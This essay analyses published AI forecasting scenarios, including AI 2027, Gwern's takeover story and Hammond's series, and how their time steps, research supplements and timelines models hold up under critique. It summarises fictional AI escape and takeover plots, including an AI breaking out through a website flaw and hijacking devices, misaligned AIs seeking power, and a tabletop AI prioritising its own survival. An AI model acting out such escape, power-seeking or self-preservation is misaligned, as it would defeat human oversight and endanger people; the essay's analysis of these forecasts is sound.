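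Selection bias is also a problem, because people study this essay for how well it turned out, and other dated forecasts did worse. *What 2025 looks like*, written by a LessWrong team member in 2023 and modeled on Kokotajlo's essay, has unemployment at 10% to 20% by 2025. The American rate stayed below 5% that year. A reader had offered to bet up to $600 that it wouldn't reach 10% in any month of 2025. The author, who had aimed for a story that felt "quite plausible" rather than the most likely one, declined.

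*Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) also found that events had generally moved more slowly than predicted. One prediction was that by the end of 2023, AI would be able to pick up a random computer game and earn an achievement in it, but it still couldn't quite do so in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that an AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test, by the end of 2025. The best score it cites is 37.2%. Since other bullish forecasters overshot, Kokotajlo didn't do well just by being bullish, but with enough people making forecasts, someone was likely to do well.

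Kokotajlo anticipated some of this criticism in 2021. He challenged anyone who later cited the story's errors as evidence of poor judgment to produce a story of their own from that year. If it was as detailed and more accurate, he wrote, "I bow deeply in respect!" This is a reasonable demand of anyone who claims to be the better forecaster, because hindsight makes mistakes look obvious and a critic who predicted nothing in 2021 could not have been wrong. It would also be unfair to compare a story this detailed with a few safe generalities.

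The challenge can't settle whether the method works, though. A critic can point out that the internet hasn't split into four without writing a rival story. And very few people were writing dated stories in 2021, so being the best of them might be only weak evidence for the method. A proper test would need many writers working one year at a time, a similar group forecasting in some other way, and someone grading all of them by the same rules.

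Collier asked how much the essay's success should make people trust *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either". The later forecast covers fewer years ahead, but its accuracy depends on many more technological changes, including an intelligence explosion.

### Why the story stops at 2026

Kokotajlo originally meant to continue the story until it reached a singularity, extinction, utopia or something similar. He posted the first five years so that readers' comments could help him write the rest, but he found the takeover that came next difficult and confusing to write. In his introduction to *AI 2027*, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he had "chickened out".

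OpenAI hired him about a year after the essay came out, and according to Alexander, he was limited in what he could speculate about in public while he worked there. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which produced the sequel, *AI 2027*.

Stopping at 2026 made the essay easier to agree with. Kokotajlo noticed that many readers who thought AGI was more than twenty years away found the story about right. He thought they hadn't looked closely at what the story's AIs could already do. In his later note, he asked them to name any ability that AIs would need to speed up AI research or take over the world but that his 2026 AIs didn't already have in some weak but fast-improving form.

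## 2022 to early 2025: time steps, compression and where stories stop

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay had one chapter for each year. Later writers used very different time steps. One counted in seconds and weekdays, and another moved four years at a time.

*It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, has the smallest time steps. It describes a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from obscurity to control of the world within weeks. The headings run 1 Second, 1 Minute, 1 Hour, 1 Day, 1 Week, 1 Month. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts an experiment and goes out to the bars. At three in the morning, with nobody watching the logs, the model works out that it is an agent in a world, and it soon copies itself onto a stranger's server. "1 Week" is by far the longest chapter, and Gwern splits it by day. On Friday the AI exploits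 a flaw in a cryptocurrency, on Saturday it spends the proceeds on computing power, and on Sunday it breaks into about a billion devices, and by the end of the month it has won. Three more headings, 1 Year, 1 Decade and 1 Century, have no text under them.

The economist Samuel Hammond took much bigger steps in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series from his blog Second Best about what AI will do to government. Part III goes from 2024 to 2039 in four-year blocks, adds a chapter for "2040 and beyond", and ends just before 2045. It follows a default path on which the American government hardly adapts. Part II ends by predicting that the US government of 2040 will look as strange to people today as that of the 1940s would have looked to people before industrialisation. A story has to span many years to show a change that large, and four-year steps suit tax collection, courts and civil service reform,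 which rarely look very different from one month to the next.

L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) has three parts, covering 2025 to 2027, 2027 to 2030 and 2030 to 2040, followed by a brief look beyond. Each part is arranged by theme, so the story covers 2026 separately for the AI companies, the software business, the mathematicians and the governments. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* (2025) follows events through to a takeover within two years.

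In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander named Clymer and L Rudolf L as predecessors and said the AI Futures Project's scenario was more detailed than theirs. The project also offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to its scenario, and gave the stories by Clymer, Hammond and L Rudolf L as examples that would have been good enough.

| Story | Period | Time step | Where it stops | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
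| Gwern | One month in "20XX" | One second at first, then longer and longer | Just after the AI takes over | To help readers imagine a hard takeoff using only known kinds of neural network |
| Hammond | 2024 to about 2045 | Four years | As engineers are about to switch on a superintelligence | Scenario planning, and to show that the order of AI risks matters |
| L Rudolf L | 2025 to 2040 and a little after | Parts of about three, three and ten years | Long after AIs have taken over most decisions | To make concrete guesses instead of "banal generalities" |
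| *AI 2027* | Mid-2025 onwards | Several months, then one month, then faster summary | After superintelligence, in two different endings | Predictive accuracy, with claims concrete enough to check later |

### Why *AI 2027* slows down

*AI 2027* has fifteen chapters before it splits into its two endings. Five cover mid-2025 to the end of 2026, and ten cover January to October 2027.

*AI 2027* is oddly arranged for a forecast, because its time steps get shorter as its predictions become less certain. A weather service does the reverse, predicting tomorrow hour by hour and next week day by day, and the parts of L Rudolf L's forecast also cover longer periods as they get further away. *AI 2027* describes its forecast as "substantially more grounded" up to the end of 2026, a period it could predict mostly by extending straight lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 the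 AIs in the story speed up AI research, which bends the lines upwards by an amount that is much harder to predict. The AI Futures Project describes April 2027 as the last point in the scenario that feels anything like a robust prediction, and six of the monthly chapters come after it.

The size of the steps depends on how much the authors think will happen, and has little to do with how much they know. Gwern's arithmetic supposes that the world uses *k* times as much of something in each period as in the one before. If it uses 1 unit in the latest period, it used 1/*k* in the previous one, 1/*k*² in the one before that, and so on, which adds up to *k*/(*k* − 1). The latest period therefore accounts for (*k* − 1)/*k* of everything used so far. That share is half if use doubles each period, and nine-tenths if it grows tenfold. With tenfold growth each year, the last of a series of yearly chapters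 would have to cover nine times as much as all the earlier ones put together.

Research progress is the most important quantity in *AI 2027*. The AI R&D progress multiplier reaches 10 by June 2027, so one calendar month contains ten months of ordinary algorithmic progress, which *AI 2027* rounds to a year. At that rate, a yearly chapter would contain a decade of progress. The table shows the same calculation for other chapters, assuming that each multiplier holds for the whole chapter and that "early 2026" lasts four months.

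| Chapter | Multiplier | Ordinary algorithmic progress in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 6 months |
| January 2027 | 3 | 3 months |
| March 2027 | 4 | 4 months |
| June 2027 | 10 | 10 months |
| August 2027 | 25 | About 2 years |
| September 2027 | 50 | About 4 years |

So the monthly chapters are not short enough to offset the speedup in research. The September 2027 chapter covers only a month, but it contains more research progress than any other chapter in the table. At that month's pace, the six months of ordinary progress in the early 2026 chapter would take less than four days.

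Months still make sense because people make most of the big decisions before the split, and presidents and committees don't work fifty times faster just because the AIs do. A single chapter for 2027 could cover China stealing a model, AIs taking over AI research and the government setting up an oversight committee. But it would make DeepCent look level with OpenBrain, hiding the gap of only two months that makes the committee's October decision so hard. At OpenBrain's September rate, two months amounts to more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

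Monthly chapters also show how much can change during a short delay. In May, OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense gives everyone working on its models two months to get a security clearance. That would normally be quick, but OpenBrain makes more than a year of algorithmic progress, measured at the ordinary pace, in that time.

### What a summary leaves out

In Hammond's block for 2028 to 2031, many office workers lose their jobs and Congress panics. The first proposals go nowhere, but a flurry of reforms eventually follows on issues that had been deadlocked. He doesn't say which reforms, or whether they came before or after the worst of the job losses, so a reader can't judge whether one caused the other. He also says in passing that alignment gets easier as models get bigger, whereas a month-by-month story would have had to show someone running a test and believing the result.

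Readers of *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* found a similar gap. In the story, researchers know by 2027 how to decide during training whether a model will let people change its goals later. Much of the story's later optimism about controlling AI depends on this property, called corrigibility. One commenter thought the passage important if true. Another asked whether it just "handwavily" announced that the problem was solved. A commenter replied that it did, and that this was why the author's reasoning would be worth hearing.

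A scenario can also stop mentioning its main actors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google dominate L Rudolf L's story until the early 2030s and then disappear from it. One reader inferred from this that the companies had probably replaced the US government, since they would have had the robots to do it. L Rudolf L disagreed, expecting politicians to notice such an obvious threat to their power, but acknowledged that the scenario doesn't mention companies in the mid and late 2030s.

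Longer steps can look like slower progress. Another commenter complained that AI seemed to "mysteriously decelerate" around 2030. L Rudolf L disagreed, replying that AIs keep improving AI at unprecedented speed but still have to wait for expensive experiments, and that by then so little depends on raw intelligence that people hardly notice the gains. The final part may have added to the confusion by covering ten years of improvement in a few pages.

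The underlying disagreement was about how fast robots can build more robots. In the story, robot factories are on course to cover Mars by 2055. A commenter calculated that one square mile of factory would cover most of the planet's 55 million square miles after about 25 doublings. At one doubling a year, that takes 25 years. But the commenter thought technology closer to physical limits might double in a week, as grass or algae can, which would cut the time to less than six months. A writer who expects yearly doubling can reasonably use ten-year parts, but one who expects weekly doubling needs steps of weeks, so choosing a time step means making an assumption about how fast takeoff will be.

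Even at the slower rate, a lot happens in the last years of *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*. Robots do the work of about 1 billion people in 2035, 600 billion in 2039 and 4.5 trillion in 2040. If none of them wear out, 87% of the robot workforce of 2040 is less than a year old. The story covers this growth in a few sentences, after spending whole sections on the software business of 2025 and 2026. In 2037, while the US and China have weapons on the way to each other's bases on Mars, AI diplomats agree to divide the solar system, but the story doesn't describe their negotiations.

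Small time steps don't remove the problem, because no human timescale is fine enough to follow what the AIs do. On the Monday of Gwern's week, the researcher who started it all spends the day arguing on social media, while copies of the AI learn from simulations at up to a billion seconds of experience per second, or more than 100,000 years an hour. Gwern covers this learning in a sentence about thousands of years passing.

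### How precise is a month?

Over the twelve months of 2027, the AIs in *AI 2027* go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. *AI 2027* says in boxes within the story that this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, so it might take ten weeks or five years. A chapter heading like "August 2027" is therefore far more exact than the forecast itself, and readers are much more likely to remember the month than the uncertainty described in the boxes.

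Their defence is that claims about the future are usually too vague to be useful, and that concrete ones let people work out years later who was right. This is a good argument for the chapters on 2025 and 2026, but a weaker one for late 2027, because if the story has gone wrong by then, as the authors expected it might, readers will learn little from whether a particular event happened in August or October.

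It helps to separate an event's date from the time between events. Gwern gives hours and weekdays but no year, and Critch's Day 1 has no year either. Gwern still makes a strong claim about how quickly one event could lead to another. The months in *AI 2027* are also most useful when read as intervals. The superhuman coder arrives in March and the superhuman AI researcher in August, five months later. If the coder arrived in 2029 instead, people could still check whether the researcher followed about five months later. The same factor of five would put that gap between one month and just over two years, a wide range that still excludes ten years.

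### Where to stop

Hammond's story stops just before superintelligence. In a rich free city in Solano County, California, engineers have just finished training a model on a machine with billions of times the computing power of all human brains combined. They know the danger but want to turn the model on anyway, and no government is left that could stop them. The ending suits his argument that the earlier, milder effects of AI may destroy the institutions people need for the later, more dangerous stage. It also means he never has to describe the superintelligence's goals or actions.

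But he does have to explain why superintelligence takes about fifteen years to follow human-level AI, which is possible by 2029 in his story. He says a shortage of data and computing power prevents an immediate jump. That might account for a few years, but it is a weak explanation for fifteen in a world where AIs run companies, speed up science and have few regulators to slow them down.

An author who stops at the takeover, as Gwern and Clymer do, doesn't have to describe the world afterwards. Gwern jokes about this with empty headings. The author still has to explain how the AI wins, and Gwern does this in uneven detail. The story goes step by step through the break-in that lets the AI escape, an ordinary attack on a badly written website, but gives about a paragraph to the swarm of tiny machines that kills everyone.

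The speed of Gwern's takeover also depends on a single choice by the AI. After escaping, it considers hiding for years or even decades, which would improve its chances if nobody had noticed the escape. It can't be sure of that, so it attacks at once, which Gwern calls the biggest mistake it ever makes. If the AI had waited, the story would have needed chapters that covered much more time, and Gwern would have had to work out what governments and companies did in the meantime. A takeover within two years, like Clymer's, also avoids most of that work, since most of the laws and many of the people in office will not change in that time.

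L Rudolf L continues the story long after the point where other authors stop, and so has to explain why people are still alive. In the story, researchers learn to control AIs' goals in time, and any rogue AI faces too many rivals to defeat them all. People lose power anyway, because states that get their wealth and soldiers from machines no longer need people. By 2040 even the owners of the robots don't understand what the robots are doing. This is plausible, and it also means the author doesn't have to explain what the robots are doing. Continuing to 2040 raises a question that an author who stopped in 2030 wouldn't have had to answer. One reader asked why it should matter whether humans understand the world if they have AIs that are fully on their side.

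*AI 2027* says that ending with the general claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find some way to win would have thrown away much of the project's value. It therefore describes the AI's strategy, while comparing the task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The comparison suggests that the strategy in those chapters is much harder to predict than the winner, as in a game between a grandmaster and a beginner, but a story has to supply specific moves.

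## 2024 to April 2025: trend lines and research supplements behind AI 2027

Eli Lifland, with a little help from Kokotajlo, wrote the first draft of what became *AI 2027* in early 2024, more than a year before it came out. Lifland described the work to Filan (2026) in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Larsen joined around mid-2024, and from then on all three worked on every part of the story. Dean worked part-time, mostly on computing power and security.

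The *AI 2027* team kept Kokotajlo's 2021 method of writing one period at a time. According to *AI 2027*, once they reached an ending, they scrapped the whole draft and started again. Kokotajlo calls their first attempt the "practice scenario".

Starting again gives authors another chance to fix the implausible steps that had troubled Kokotajlo in 2021. But it also reduces the method's advantage, because authors already know how the previous version ended.

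Lifland gave an example of another problem with choosing the most likely event at each step. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, a writer who picks the most likely option every month will never include it, although the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few shocks of this kind. More of them would have made the story as a whole more realistic, but also easier to criticize, because any particular shock is very unlikely.

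AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. The AI Futures Project thanks many of them by name, including Ajeya Cotra, whose compute figures Kokotajlo had borrowed in 2021; Samuel Hammond, who had written his own scenario; and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI methods. The list doesn't show what any of them objected to or whether AI 2027 was changed as a result.

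Alexander began volunteering in October 2024. He spent much less time on the project than the others, but Lifland thinks his rewrites of several drafts, including the final one, probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

When the team started, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, so they gave OpenBrain a clear lead. The real race had tightened by the time they were close to publishing, but they left the lead in because changing it would have affected every later chapter. For similar reasons, they kept the story in 2027 after Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028. Lifland now thinks they could have predicted the closer race, because OpenAI's lead came mostly from a head start in using large amounts of compute.

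### From GPT-4 to Agent-1

*AI 2027* came with five research supplements, on compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander complained that many readers had missed them, and said they turned a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". Kokotajlo later went over the history with Lifland and gave a more mixed account, saying that they had worked on the story and the supplements in parallel for months, and that some supplements had affected the story far more than others.

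The compute forecast affected the story most directly. The team made a first version in early 2024 and copied the figures from it and later versions straight into the story. Compute figures are easy to update late in the writing, because a somewhat larger or smaller data centre rarely changes what anyone in the story does.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, counted the world's AI chips in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2024. He expected chips to get 1.35 times better each year and production to grow 1.65 times, so the world's total AI compute would grow about 2.25 times a year. He also expected the leading company's share of that total to grow about 1.5 times a year, so its compute would grow about 3.4 times a year.

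The story's training runs follow from this. Training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training Agent-1 takes 200 times as much, 4 × 10²⁷. Dean dates GPT-4's training to mid-2022 and Agent-1's to between July 2025 and February 2026. A 200-fold increase over roughly three and a half years works out to about 4.5-fold a year, or a doubling about every five and a half months.

That is faster than the 3.4 times a year that Dean forecast for the leading company's compute, but part of the increase comes from longer training. GPT-4 trained for three months and Agent-1 trains for eight. Compute per month rises only 75-fold, which works out at the same yearly rate as Dean's forecast.

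Readers can also rebuild the Agent-1 figure from Dean's table. While Agent-1 trains, the world has the equivalent of 18 million H100s. OpenBrain uses 9% of them and devotes 40% of its share, or 648,000, to training. Each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Running at 30% of that speed for eight months, they do about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The trend line gives the size of Agent-1's training run, but not the 50% by which Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic research in the story. To estimate that, the forecasters had to judge what a model of that size could do if OpenBrain trained it mainly to help with AI research. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a straight line on a graph "a great place for a forecast to start", which fairly describes how they used this one.

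The story also influenced the compute forecast. Dean's estimates of how many chips exist and who owns them are mostly independent of the plot, but his estimates of how the leading company uses its chips in 2027 assume that AI progresses as fast as it does in the story. The share of the company's compute used for experiments rises from 6% in 2026 to 35% in late 2027, because by then automated researchers have more ideas than the company can test. Dean labelled these usage estimates a best guess rather than an informed forecast. They help make the story consistent, but they aren't separate evidence that it is right.

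### What the AIs want, and who can steal them

The AI goals supplement grew out of a list of hypotheses about what OpenBrain's AIs would want, which the authors needed to know but couldn't determine. An AI might, for example, follow its company's written rules or do what the company had intended. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed about which of these was the more likely form of success.

AI 2027 gives its AIs instrumentally convergent goals, such as gaining knowledge, resources and influence, which help with almost any other aim. In the story, training rewards these goals so often that the AIs come to pursue them for their own sake. Kokotajlo said this choice came largely from early versions of the supplement. Lifland recalled giving this outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, which is low for something the whole race ending depends on, but he thought any specific goal would be unlikely.

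The supplement is less helpful on whether the AIs would be misaligned at all. Lifland told Filan that misalignment was probably just the team's median view when they started. They worked out the details at a whiteboard, asking at each point in the story what the AIs wanted and why. Unlike the compute forecast, this work had no inputs to measure or curve to extend.

The security forecast assesses whether a determined government could steal OpenBrain's models, using a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. In early 2026 OpenBrain is at level 2, typical of a fast-growing technology company with about 3,000 employees, and can stop only low-priority attacks by capable hacking groups. It reaches level 3 by mid-2026, which should keep out top criminal gangs. Stopping a government takes level 4 or 5, so China can still steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Kokotajlo says this work confirmed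 that a theft was likely and informed some of the cyberattacks in the scenario, but didn't change the story much.

### Dividing human years by a multiplier

To estimate the time from one milestone to the next, the takeoff forecast starts with how long OpenBrain's human researchers would need without the new AI, then divides that by the AI R&D progress multiplier. In Lifland's rough example, humans would need three years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. With a multiplier of 5, it takes about seven months.

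The forecast bases its multipliers on rough calculations and surveys. The questions included how much better a company's top researcher is than its median researcher at choosing experiments, and how much research would slow down with a tenth of the compute for experiments. Lifland considers the human-only times the weakest part of the method because it's hard even to know how to ask about them. The forecast also leaves out growth in compute during takeoff, which would make takeoff faster.

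The practice scenario had used a simplified version of an existing takeoff model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Later work helped determine which milestones to include, how to space them and what multiplier to give each. Kokotajlo and Lifland can't remember whether it changed the overall speed. They were still working on the model at the last minute and mostly used it as a sanity check.

In its review of *AI 2027*, the magazine *Inference* disputed the multipliers. The reviewer expected a superhuman coder to make research 1.2 to 3 times faster, instead of 5, because AI companies are short of computing power for experiments rather than people to write code. By the reviewer's count, OpenBrain's 200,000 automated coders would have only about 25 H100s each for experiments. The reviewer would rather have a sixth as many coders and use the spare chips for experiments. If human researchers would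 need three years, a multiplier of 5 gives the story's seven months, while 3 gives a year and 1.2 gives two and a half years.

### Two ways to date the superhuman coder

The story's title depends on *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder. By their definition, a company has one when it can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

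One of their methods, time-horizon extension, starts from METR's measurements. In March 2025 the best public model could complete tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes, with 80% reliability. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years on the same kind of test, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Their median estimate of the horizon's doubling time was 4.5 months. They then added a few months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, subtracted about a month because companies have better models than they release, and allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

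The result depends heavily on whether the doublings keep the same pace. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a steady exponential, 45% to a superexponential curve, on which the doublings get faster, and 10% to one on which they slow down. For the superexponential, the authors assumed that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes time *T*, the next takes 0.9*T*, then 0.81*T*, and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is

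*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.9²*T* + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹*T* = 10*T*(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

This never exceeds 10*T*, however large *n* gets. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

Lifland's target of ten years is 20,000 hours of work, or 80,000 times the 15 minutes he started with, so reaching it takes just over 16 doublings. Before any of the other adjustments, those doublings take 73 months at a steady pace and 37 months on the superexponential curve. Raising the target to a hundred years adds 15 months at a steady pace but only a little over two on the superexponential curve, which is almost vertical by then. The target, which people disagree about wildly, therefore matters much less on this curve than at a steady pace. The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last matters much more, since at 5%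 reaching Lifland's target would take 51 months instead of 37.

The other method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from five of the seven AI research engineering tasks in METR's RE-Bench. It fits a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, to the best scores so far. The best score was about 0.6, and in 2026 the curve reaches 1.5, roughly what the best human could get in eight hours. The method then identifies what an AI with that score would still be unable to do, and estimates how long it would take to close each gap at the 2024 rate of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made separate estimates.

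| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks that take people about a month | 18 months | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from vague instructions without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Managing several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning a company's specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
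| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These are medians with wide ranges. Lifland's 80% interval for becoming cheap and fast enough runs from one month to four years. His medians add up to about three and a half years and FutureSearch's to just over six, before accounting for AI speeding up the work.

The gaps method gave a median of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland trusted it more than the time-horizon method, which gave 2027 for both him and Jurkovic. After considering factors outside the models, Lifland put his median at 2030, Jurkovic at 2028 and FutureSearch at 2033. According to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch added its extra year mainly because governments might intervene and AI companies might have setbacks or not make superhuman coders their top priority.

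*Inference*'s review of *AI 2027* objected to the S-shaped curve. Evidence that benchmark scores follow such curves came from multiple-choice tests of older models, which improved because companies trained them on more text with more compute. Scores on tasks like RE-Bench improve mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing particular kinds of tasks. The reviewer suspected that this produces narrower skills, and so saw little reason to expect the same curve. This is a good objection to the curve's shape, but the curve was only one source for the date. Lifland's own 80% interval for reaching a score of 1.5 ran from September 2025 to the start of 2031.

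*Comments on AI 2027* objected to the list of gaps because people are bad at listing the abilities a job requires, so they tend to discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. A reply pointed out that it was usually more obvious with earlier benchmarks that a high score would be nowhere near enough. The "anything else" row is meant to cover gaps nobody has thought of. Lifland allowed 5.5 months for it, less than he allowed for AI to become cheap and fast, which seems optimistic if this objection is right.

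### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast and its code, much of it about the superexponential curve. The date at which the curve becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% by which each later doubling time shrinks, so even an AI with a starting horizon of a nanosecond would reach any target by that date. A Reddit user had tried something similar with the full model, cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

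Lifland answered that the starting horizon and the shape of the curve aren't independent. The argument for faster doublings is that someone who can carry out a hundred-year project has most of the skills needed for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many new things. This argument is much weaker for very short tasks, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of a superexponential curve. That answers the nanosecond example but doesn't justify the 10% figure, which had no range of uncertainty in the original model. Lifland later told Filan that they had chosen it crudely because it seemed roughly reasonable.

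titotal also found an argument that pointed the wrong way. The authors had said that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and had counted this in favour of a superexponential. But if a company used to wait seven months and now waits one, its releases are closer together than the advances behind them, so progress looks faster than it really was. The authors agreed to remove the argument. They also admitted that a graph they had shared on social media didn't represent a typical run of their model, and that they should have said more clearly that their "exponential" case also speeds up once AI helps with research. They paid titotal $500.

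Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't concede the bigger points. titotal wanted more of the model to rest on data and objected to their adjusting its results by judgement. They replied that there isn't enough data to forecast AGI that way, and that leaving out an important factor because nobody has measured it would make the forecast worse. They considered their model the least bad available and challenged others to build a better one.

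*Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomed the substance of titotal's post but argued that in places it demanded too close a fit to past data. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* defended the use of imperfect forecasts, though its author had been suspicious enough of superexponential growth to set its probability to about zero when experimenting with the code. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, someone who ruled out superexponential growth but accepted the rest of the model would still see more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

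The most damaging errors were in how the model handled AI that speeds up AI research. Another outside reader, Peter Johnson, helped Lifland find one of them, which Lifland corrected in May 2025, before titotal's post. The model had assumed that doubling the speed of research doubles the speed of software progress, but discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so the gain is smaller. Correcting this added 13 months to the time-horizon median and 8 months to the gaps median. Together with smaller changes, the correction moved the time-horizon median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030.

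The other error was a bug in the code, which Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged in December 2025. The multiplier was supposed to rise gradually on the way to the superhuman coder. In their example, it starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, and it should have been 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. As a result, the forecast put the arrival of superhuman coders about nine months too early. In their reply to titotal, Kokotajlo and Lifland had said they hadn't had time to look closely at the part of the critique about these speedups, which seemed intuitively reasonable to them.

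### Did the supplements produce the story?

The authors picked 2027 before they built the published timelines model, so these errors did not directly undermine the story. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the project started. He thought AIs were already very good at most things except long projects, and that companies had barely begun to train them on those. He also had an early, very crude version of the gaps method. The later modelling helped move his median to 2028, but the story's date did not change.

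Readers on LessWrong argued about what this meant, and one suspected that the authors had adjusted the technical details to fit their intuitions. Lifland replied that he had tried not to do this but probably had to some extent, and agreed that having so many adjustable numbers was a reason to distrust the forecast. A member of the team that built the website compared the timelines work to a rough calculation a blogger does mid-post to check that an idea isn't crazy. Kokotajlo called that comparison somewhat accurate but thought it undersold the work. *Inference* reviewed *AI 2027* more harshly, writing that the scenario read like a "backwards rationalisation" of the singularity.

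The supplements on compute and AI goals shaped the plot of AI 2027, but the criticism that the supplements were decoration is closer to the truth about timelines. Lifland told Filan that the timelines and takeoff forecasts were mainly "an explanation of our reasoning", partly because moving the story by a year or changing the speed of takeoff would have taken so much work.

Kokotajlo says the team would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had convinced them that 2027 was implausible. The model was therefore a check on the story, but a weak one. Lifland's 80% interval from the gaps method ran from 2025 to after 2050, which is so wide that the model could hardly have ruled out 2027. It could have given 2027 a very low probability, but the team chose many of its inputs by judgement, and they already favoured short timelines. FutureSearch's estimates were a better test because they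 came from outside the team, and they put the median five years later than the story did.

In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that the scenario could "show receipts", and pointed readers to the research supplements. The front page more cautiously described the story as a best guess informed by trends, exercises, expert feedback and experience. But the timelines supplement had no prominent disclaimer about how much it depended on judgement until December 2025.

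### The model that replaced it

That month the AI Futures Project also published the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which combines timelines and takeoff. Its first main milestone is the Automated Coder, which only has to replace a company's human coders and needn't be 30 times faster and more numerous. Despite this lower bar, the model puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because AI speeds up research less before that point in the new model.

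The new model extends time horizons according to how much computing power and algorithmic progress goes into AI, rather than by calendar date, so progress can slow if investment does. In its account of takeoff, AIs get better at choosing experiments when software becomes ten times more efficient, which raises research effort by *M* powers of ten. The next tenfold improvement requires cumulative research to grow by *β* powers of ten. If *M* is greater than *β*, each improvement raises research effort by more than enough to produce the next, and progress keeps accelerating without more chips.

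The forecast still includes superexponential growth, in which each doubling of AIs' time horizon takes less time than the last. Lifland now puts the probability of this at about 90%, twice his original figure, though with a wide range for how quickly the doublings speed up. He argues that AIs will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of every length, and that their time horizon will then be infinite.

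A physicist disputed this in the comments under the AI Futures Project's announcement, arguing that an AI able to do ten years of human work would already exceed what most programmers do in a career, and that its horizon could keep growing exponentially without ever becoming infinite. The physicist gave the example of chess programs, which are far better than any human but still can't solve infinitely long puzzles. The forecasters replied with a simple model of two lines, showing how much humans and AIs achieve as they work longer. At present AIs start ahead and humans overtake them on longer tasks, and the time horizon is the point where the lines cross. If AIs come to benefit as much from extra time as humans do, the lines never cross. The physicist doubted that the lines are straight, since in practice extra time brings AIs less and less benefit and eventually none.

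## Tabletop exercises as a drafting tool

Trend lines helped the *AI 2027* team decide how large a model OpenBrain could train, but not how the American president or China would respond. For such questions, the team could draw on tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which people act as companies, governments or AIs and decide what happens next.

The AI Futures Project's game takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a Montréal group's listing for one session, describes a version in which the roles are the US government, the leaders and the safety team of a top AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs.

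Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months. Players do what their characters would realistically do, given what those characters know and want. A facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and decides whether contested moves succeed, rolling dice if the result is uncertain. If the American player orders a cyberattack on a Chinese data centre, for example, the facilitator decides how much damage it does, and the Chinese player must accept the result. Eight turns would fill the four hours and cover between eight months and two years.

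The AI's goals are also set by a dice roll. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, an AI researcher, describes playing the AI in a game with about a dozen people. His roll produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. It grew more capable each round, at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. The game therefore can't test how fast takeoff will be or how likely misalignment is, because the organisers set the pace in advance and leave the AI's alignment to the dice.

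### Why it starts in April 2027

When the game begins, an American company has just built a superhuman coder, and China has stolen the coder's weights and can run its own copy. The AI Futures Project starts the game at the last point it felt able to predict with much confidence. It thought major government intervention was unlikely before anyone had automated research engineering, but it expected governments to consider extreme moves after April 2027. It also doubted that any AI company would soon be secure enough to keep China out, and the race seemed to be getting closer.

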